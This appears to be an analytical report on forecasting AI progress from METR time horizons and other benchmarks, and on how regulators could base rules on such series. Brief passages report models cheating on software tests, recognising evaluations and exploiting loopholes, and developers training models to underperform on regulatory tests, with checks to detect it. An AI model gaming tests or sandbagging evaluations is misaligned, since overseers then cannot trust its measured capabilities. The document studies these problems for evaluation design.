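In one of its regular surveys, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record when the survey opened as 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR posted a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

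The result was still below the experts' median forecast for 31 December, but it came surprisingly early. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the record had risen 84% of the way to that forecast.

The whole jump reflects progress made before those 18 days. METR had tested the model in March, before the institute collected its first answer, but had not published the result when the survey opened. The 1.5-hour record belonged to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February.

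The jump since February was new capability, though its size is uncertain. Metavert lists 95% confidence intervals of 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos Preview. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the models would be only about 1.6 standard errors on a logarithmic scale. METR gave both models the same tasks, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that.

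The missing result matters a great deal to anyone extrapolating to the end of the year:

| Assumed doubling time | Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April | Starting from 3.1 hours on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 13.2 hours |

A forecaster who started from the posted record and applied METR's original seven-month doubling time would get the experts' median. The panellists may not have calculated it this way, but for anyone who did, not knowing about Mythos Preview changed the answer about as much as using a doubling time of seven months instead of four.

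A late result can't explain the panel's longer-range forecasts. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030, its doubling time would be almost three years. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Medians from separate questions need not form a consistent path, but the experts evidently expected progress to slow sharply.

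### What the forecasters could have known

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, so everyone who answered in May could have known it existed, but only those who answered in the last four days could have seen its time horizon. The institute's summary doesn't separate early answers from late ones.

Panellists had also been warned about the quality of the data. On 2 April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

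Some forecasters were already more confident of fast progress than the public panel, whose median of three hours implies about a 50% chance of reaching that level. In a 19 April copy of Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, a play-money prediction market, traders gave an 86% chance that METR would estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026.

METR knew more than either group. Metavert reports that METR judged that the best models inside AI companies probably had 80% horizons of three to four hours between 16 February and 16 March. So some companies probably had models in March near the level the median expert expected for December. METR published this estimate on 19 May, eight days after the survey closed.

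Including unreleased models can also change the estimated pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. A document released with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR's later figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

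### What METR has posted since

METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no 80% horizon and no 50% estimate that METR considered robust. METR still believed Sol was not far above the state of the art, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October, Mythos Preview was still the newest model in it.

The record of 3 hours 6 minutes had therefore stood for five months, though progress had probably continued. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can handle week-long tasks. If that is right and means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be roughly four to ten hours, because METR's 80% horizons for recent models are about four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. Even four hours is above every group's median forecast.

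Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially in METR's new measurements of 20 November, but results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The wording of the question determines whether a horizon from the new tasks can settle a forecast made in April. The institute's summary refers to the longest horizon "achieved" by the end of 2026, which may or may not cover a model released that December and measured the following February.

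### LiveCodeBench Pro and its 15 problems

An earlier survey by the same institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. It asked for predictions of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark with quarterly problem sets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had a score of 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the survey closed, so here too the model was public before its score.

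According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% therefore corresponds to about two problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The best single score rose fivefold, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five.

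If the 15 problems are a random sample of hard problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more of them about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, at least one would solve five or more about 18% of the time. The score is fair evidence that GPT-5.2's true rate was above 14%, but a poor estimate of how far above.

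The same model may score differently on later sets because the new problems may be harder or easier. Even on two equally hard sets of 15 problems, the difference between its scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points from chance alone. Newer models may also have been trained on solutions to older problems, which would raise their scores on the older sets.

The institute warns that scores on future problem sets may be lower, but says its question will resolve to at least 33%. Only the best score counts, so if a model with a true success rate of 33% took four sets of 15 problems, the highest of its scores would be about 46% on average.

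One result on 15 problems isn't enough to show that experts underestimate AI progress, but the institute has broader evidence. In a September 2025 paper, it found that both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY).

### When a benchmark loses its standing

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit. Suppose a forecaster had asked a month earlier whether any model would score at least 95% on that benchmark by the end of the year. If its faulty tests reject every correct solution to 8% of the tasks, a model that solves everything properly can score at most 92%. To reach 95%, a model would have to reproduce the particular answers that the faulty tests require, perhaps because it had seen them in training, so a "yes" would be a sign of memorisation rather than better programming.

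A "No" answer to a forecasting question would also become harder to interpret once a large developer stops publishing scores on the benchmark, because a year without a new record may only mean that fewer people ran the test.

Moving the question to a replacement benchmark is also risky. A question that automatically switched to SWE-Bench Pro on OpenAI's recommendation would have lost its second benchmark in July, when OpenAI retracted that advice. It is safer to keep the original test, name an independent organisation that will run it, and decide in advance which faults would void the question.

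Faulty tests can also affect forecasts that have already resolved. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of the group's members entered a forecasting contest for 2025 and had his weakest result relative to other participants on SWE-bench Verified, where he predicted too much progress. The benchmark's faulty tests hold scores down, which may explain part of his error.

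### Costa's requirements for a forecast

Costa lists six things that a forecast with a date should report. The right-hand column shows what each one could mean for a forecast of METR's time horizons.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact target and the group of systems it covers | The longest 80% horizon among publicly released models |
| The benchmark, its version and history, and any conversion between versions | Time Horizon 1.1, with a formula for converting results from 1.0 |
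| The model, harness, tools, scoring procedure and resource budget | The harness METR chose, its token limit, and cheating counted as failure |
| The data behind the predicted relationship, and the assumptions about missing data | Which notable models have no horizon, and why |
| The sources, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replications | One operator and one set of tasks |
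| A test on past data, with its rules fixed in advance | Forecasts from saved copies of the series, scored against later results |

Costa set out to forecast AI capabilities from the amount of computation used in training. He gave up because only seven of his 62 systems had both a computation estimate and a METR horizon, when about 18 would have had both if the gaps were random. All 19 systems without a computation estimate were closed, and they included every closed system from 2026 in the sample.

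A trend line through the seven remaining systems therefore includes no closed model from 2026. It also can't show whether computation, better algorithms or longer reasoning during the test caused the improvement. Forecasters need to know this to predict what would happen to AI progress when spending on computation slows.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by plotting time horizons against release dates, as METR does, and Costa accepts that such a model may be useful. But the model assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same rate.

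### The case for extrapolating anyway

Forecasters who extrapolate trends can argue that the usual alternative is unaided judgement, which has predicted results on several benchmarks poorly. Even a noisy trend may be a better starting point. There is little evidence for this, because few forecasts of AI progress have been compared with the outcome.

The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gives the August 2025 record as GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If that record doubled every seven months, it would reach about 8 hours by the end of August 2026. The best model METR had measured by then was Mythos Preview, at about 17.4 hours, so the forecast in this case looks to have been less than half the measured value.

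Part of the difference comes from METR's change of task set in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the forecast by the same percentage gives about 12 hours. A four-month doubling time would have given 21 hours before the adjustment and 33 after it. Mythos Preview's confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours contains both adjusted forecasts, so the comparison can't show which doubling time was right. METR also had not measured some stronger models that came out that summer.

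Another extrapolation failed quickly. *Think Fast* measured the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It used data up to April 2026 to predict that this length would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, can probably complete tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way. The estimate is rough because the tasks were almost too easy for Astra, but even the bottom of its wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour is above the forecast for 2028.

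Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In the 2025 contest, two AI Futures Project members predicted too much progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. But progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, exceeded the participants' combined forecast.

Even a well-fitted trend's forecasts become imprecise within a year or two. METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval alone is consistent with time horizons growing between 5-fold and 11-fold in one year, and between 25-fold and 130-fold in two.

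The fit also can't show when growth will slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where growth would level off. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep raising the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning.

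*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, concludes that too few forecasts have resolved to check how well calibrated forecasters are. It also notes that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so a five-year forecast will usually outlast its benchmark.

Fithian tested his alternative estimates of METR's horizons on held-out data, and they predicted it better than the standard estimates did. But this kind of test measures how well a method describes existing models and tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict next year's models.

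An accurate benchmark forecast may still be a poor forecast of useful work. Naam estimates that AI completes real tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. The task lengths extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

### Rules for settling a forecast

Forecasting questions about METR's time horizons use different rules. The August 2026 market counts models released by 31 August and allows two more months for their results. METR's new measurements appeared on 20 November, about three weeks too late. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* counts the longest horizon METR has measured by the end of the year, with no extra time. METR probably wouldn't measure a model released in December before that deadline.

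The Manifold question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows a new task set if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty, but someone has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable. Even METR's change from version 1.0 to 1.1 stretched the scale by about a fifth.

Results close to a threshold can also cause disputes. Mythos Preview passed the three-hour threshold by six minutes, so a downward revision of just over 3% would put it back below three hours. Given its confidence interval, its true horizon is almost as likely to be under three hours as over.

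The April survey question could have come with this rule: "What will be the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model released by 31 December 2026?"

| Point to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Version | METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Results from later task sets count only if METR converts them to this version. |
| Harness | The harness METR chose before its main test of the model. |
| Accepted source | METR's own website. Estimates that METR calls unreliable do not count. |
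| Cheating | Runs in which the model exploited the scoring count as failures. |
| Cutoff | The model's release date, meaning the first day any outside customer could use it. |
| Late results | Results count if METR posts them by 30 June 2027. |
| Revisions | The answer is the highest accepted value on METR's website on 30 June 2027. |
| Too few results | The question is void if METR posts no accepted result for any model released after June 2026. |

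The six-month allowance is long because GPT-5.5 still had no time horizon 132 days after its release. A shorter allowance would settle the question sooner but leave out more models released late in the year.

The final row matters because METR now has longer tasks and may stop using version 1.1. Without that row, the answer could stay at 3 hours 6 minutes, and forecasters who had expected little progress would appear the most accurate. Including the row means forecasters would also have to estimate the chance that the question becomes void.

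## Can policy rules rely on these series?

Governments can use benchmark series fairly safely as background and, with some checks, as evidence about a particular model. A rule that takes effect automatically when a posted score passes a threshold is much riskier, because nobody has to check whether any scores are late, missing or measured differently from the others.

| Use | If a result is late | If it is missing | If it is not matched with the others |
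|---|---|---|---|
| Background for judgement | The picture is a few months old | The author can name the absent models | Progress looks too fast or too slow |
| Evidence in a decision about one model | The authority can wait or run its own test | The decision rests on other evidence | The error can tip a close decision |
| Automatic trigger | The rule takes effect too late | The rule never takes effect | The rule may catch the wrong model |

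The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives policymakers background on AI capability trends. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means something like METR's 80% success rate, that figure was soon out of date, because METR posted an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May. Policymakers who had concluded from the report that agents were improving fast would still have been right, but a rule tied to the half-hour figure would have been wrong by a factor of six.

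Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Publishing scores faster would only partly help, because models have also become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

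### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which authorities assess with technical tools that include benchmarks. The European Commission can also add a model to the class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) explains that these criteria include benchmarks and evaluations.

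According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a designation should rest on an overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria, which cover benchmark results but also such things as the quality or size of the training data. Under the recital, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, which is a demanding standard. Vanschoren points out that a model with unremarkable general scores may still be good at helping with cyberattacks, and he proposes adding safety benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour.

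The closest thing to an automatic trigger in Article 51 is a computation threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can calculate this number without waiting for a benchmark operator to report results. But computation is a rough guide to ability, which also depends heavily on the quality of the training data.

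Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, show what a test based on benchmarks could look like. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They combine several benchmarks into one score, with weights from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. Their worked example multiplies a model's result on each of four tests by a weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For an invented model, the calculation looks like this:

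| Test | Weight | Model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 50% | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |
| Sum | | | 6.39 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, scores 0.99, and any model at or above that score would count as having high-impact capabilities. The invented model's total is 6.39 − 5.25 = 1.14, so it qualifies. If a second tester finds 40% on GPQA Diamond instead of 50%, the total drops to 0.81 and the model no longer qualifies. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark differed by that much.

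Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator prescribe the prompts, the randomness setting, the number of runs and the tools an agent may use. To keep costs down, they would exempt models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro from further tests.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise over time. The proposal is to review it every six months. Late benchmark results do less harm here than they would with a fixed threshold. If the newest models have no scores at the time of the review, the threshold stays too low. The rule still covers the strongest models, but it also covers some that are no longer among the most advanced, and their developers face unnecessary obligations.

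Benchmark choices also become outdated quickly. The proposed set included part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned four months after the study came out.

A rule that asks only whether a model is above or below a reference model depends mainly on the ranking, which is usually more reliable than the distances between models. Distances would matter for a proposal, cited by Zhu, that statistical agencies use benchmark scores to adjust software price indices. Agencies that adopted it would also have to consider where the scores come from, since developers supplied 26% of the scores in Zhu's data and 40% of those on the benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones.

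### Tests by government institutes

An authority that has to decide about one model can test it instead of relying on a public leaderboard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on cybersecurity tasks and published the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Estimates of how far the model trailed the closed frontier range from two months to eight:

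| Tests | Closed model used for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (about equal) | About 2 |
| AISI's 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (about equal) | 5 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (somewhat better) | More than 7 |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 (about equal) | About 8 |

The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference between two months and eight than inflated scores do, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 1 point behind Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, but 16 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of moving software from one programming language to another. This could mean that DeepSeek had tuned the model to public benchmarks, but the two tests also measure different skills.

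CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. It also controlled the harness and the token budget. For a decision about one model, this is much better evidence than the table of scores published at a model's launch.

Government institutes can also evaluate models quickly. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, in the month of its release. Such results may soon affect purchasing, since CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI that US federal agencies buy, according to NIST, its parent agency.

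Even official scores don't belong on the same chart as other evaluators' scores. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or monitor its use, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

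In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an entry of 29 May 2026 by Edwards and Emberson puts the average gap for these models since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. For cyber abilities, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate rose while AISI's fell, which is possible because they cover different skills and periods.

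Regulators have an immediate interest in these numbers. A senior AISI official put the gap between open-source and frontier models at five to seven months, while financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

The usual calculation is simple. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

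gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached the same score. Small errors in a score can change the result by months, because closed models improve in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6 in the index values published by Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and GPT-5 had come within 1.6 points of it more than eight months earlier. If Kimi K2.6's score were 2 points lower, its gap would be over eight months. Epoch AI's interval for the score runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

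If a closed model comes out on 1 January and an open model matches its score on 1 May, the true gap is four months. An analyst who uses posting dates will measure a different gap if only one of the two scores is posted late.

| Delay in posting | Closed result posted | Open result posted | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Two months, open model only | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
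| Two months, closed model only | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months |
| Two months, both models | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |

AISI compares release dates, which removes this error once both scores exist. Until then, the newest open model is missing from the comparison. For example, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post with a gap chart based on Epoch AI's index, notes that GLM-5.2 had no score yet, although AISI considered it the most cyber-capable open model at the time of its tests. A missing closed model causes the opposite error. If nobody tested the first closed model to reach a certain level, T is too late and the gap looks too short.

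Other errors also bias the results in both directions. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, but warns that faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate the lag.

A policymaker can still use the range of four to seven months. A bank that needs six months to replace vulnerable software might not get that much warning, so it should plan for four. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so AISI's range would put a comparable open model between August and November. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that particular jump.

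### Setting a trigger early enough

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards by the time any released model has a time horizon of 8 hours. Because results arrive late, the authority has to act on a lower number:

trigger = threshold / 2^((L + R) / D)

Here L is the reporting lag, R is the time the authority needs to respond, and D is now the doubling time, all in months. With a three-month lag, a four-month doubling time and an immediate response, the trigger is 8 / 2^0.75, or about 4.8 hours. By the time the authority sees a 4.8-hour result, the best released model is at about 8 hours. If the authority also needs three months to respond, the trigger falls to 2.8 hours.

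| Response time (after a 3-month lag) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 3 months | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.7 hours |

The last two columns use AISI's estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, which were 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An authority that needed three months to respond and relied on the November estimate would have set its trigger at 4.8 hours. At the faster pace, models go from 4.8 to 8 hours in about three and a half months. The reporting lag takes up three of those months, leaving the authority about two weeks to respond.

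The formula also assumes smooth growth. Mythos Preview doubled the record 80% horizon in one step, from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. A similar jump from 4.5 hours would pass both the 4.8-hour trigger and the 8-hour threshold at once, so the authority would get no warning.

A lower trigger brings more false alarms. If an estimate is as uncertain as METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, a model with a true horizon of 3 hours has about a 0.4% chance of being measured at 8 hours or more, but a 10% chance of being measured at 4.8 hours or more. With five such models and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm at a 4.8-hour trigger is about 40%. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because METR's estimates share some of their errors. Progress may also slow after the alarm, in which case companies would pay for safeguards long before anyone needed them.

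Policy rules can limit the harm from a false alarm by using the early trigger only to start a review and reserving binding duties for a confirmed result. Sarma and colleagues recommend milder triggers like this. For example, planners would revisit their assumptions if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

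Sarma and colleagues also argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want governments and philanthropists to fund continuing evaluation outside the AI companies, with new questions and closely guarded test sets. Faster evaluation would reduce the margin. With a three-month response and a four-month doubling time, cutting the evaluation lag from three months to one raises the trigger from 2.8 to 4 hours.

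### Reporting before release

Requiring developers by law to test their models and report the results before release could shorten the lag further. If the authority received each result a month before release, L would be −1 and the trigger in the same example would rise to 5.7 hours. The authority would also no longer depend on which models a leaderboard's operator had time to test, and it could prescribe the harness so that results were matched.

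According to EY (2025), the AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission when their models meet the high-capability criteria. Submitting results from a standard set of tests would be a bigger step, but Hobbhahn and colleagues' protocol could be used for it.

Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track how much AI is automating their own research. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share these figures because of competition and possible regulation, so they suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.

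The main objection is that developers would be grading their own models. Marketing gives them a reason to report high scores, and their figures tend to be a few points above independent ones. But a rule that imposes duties on developers of high-scoring models would give them a reason to report low scores. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, a developer could lower a model's scores by training it to do badly on the relevant tests or by making too little effort to bring out what it can do.

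They expect a low score to hurt a developer's reputation with customers, which seems right for a model on sale but hardly applies to one used only internally. They would also ban training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. This check matters most for agent tasks, where Hobbhahn and colleagues think a weak effort is easier to disguise than on question-and-answer tests.

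Government purchasing creates the opposite incentive. If agencies favour models with high scores, developers gain by training for the official tests, especially when the questions are public. But developers can't assess their own models unless they have the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that an authority could keep a hidden test set alongside the public one, to catch models that do suspiciously well or badly on the public questions.

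If regulators relied on public leaderboards, developers could also become less willing to cooperate with operators such as METR and ARC Prize. If legal duties applied only to models with high scores, a developer could avoid them by refusing access to its model. The law could remove that advantage by setting a deadline for obtaining a score, after which the authority would test the model itself or presume that it had crossed the threshold. The authority could download an open-weight model and start testing immediately. It would need a legal right of access to test a closed model. For a model that never leaves the company, it would need a reporting duty that doesn't depend on release.
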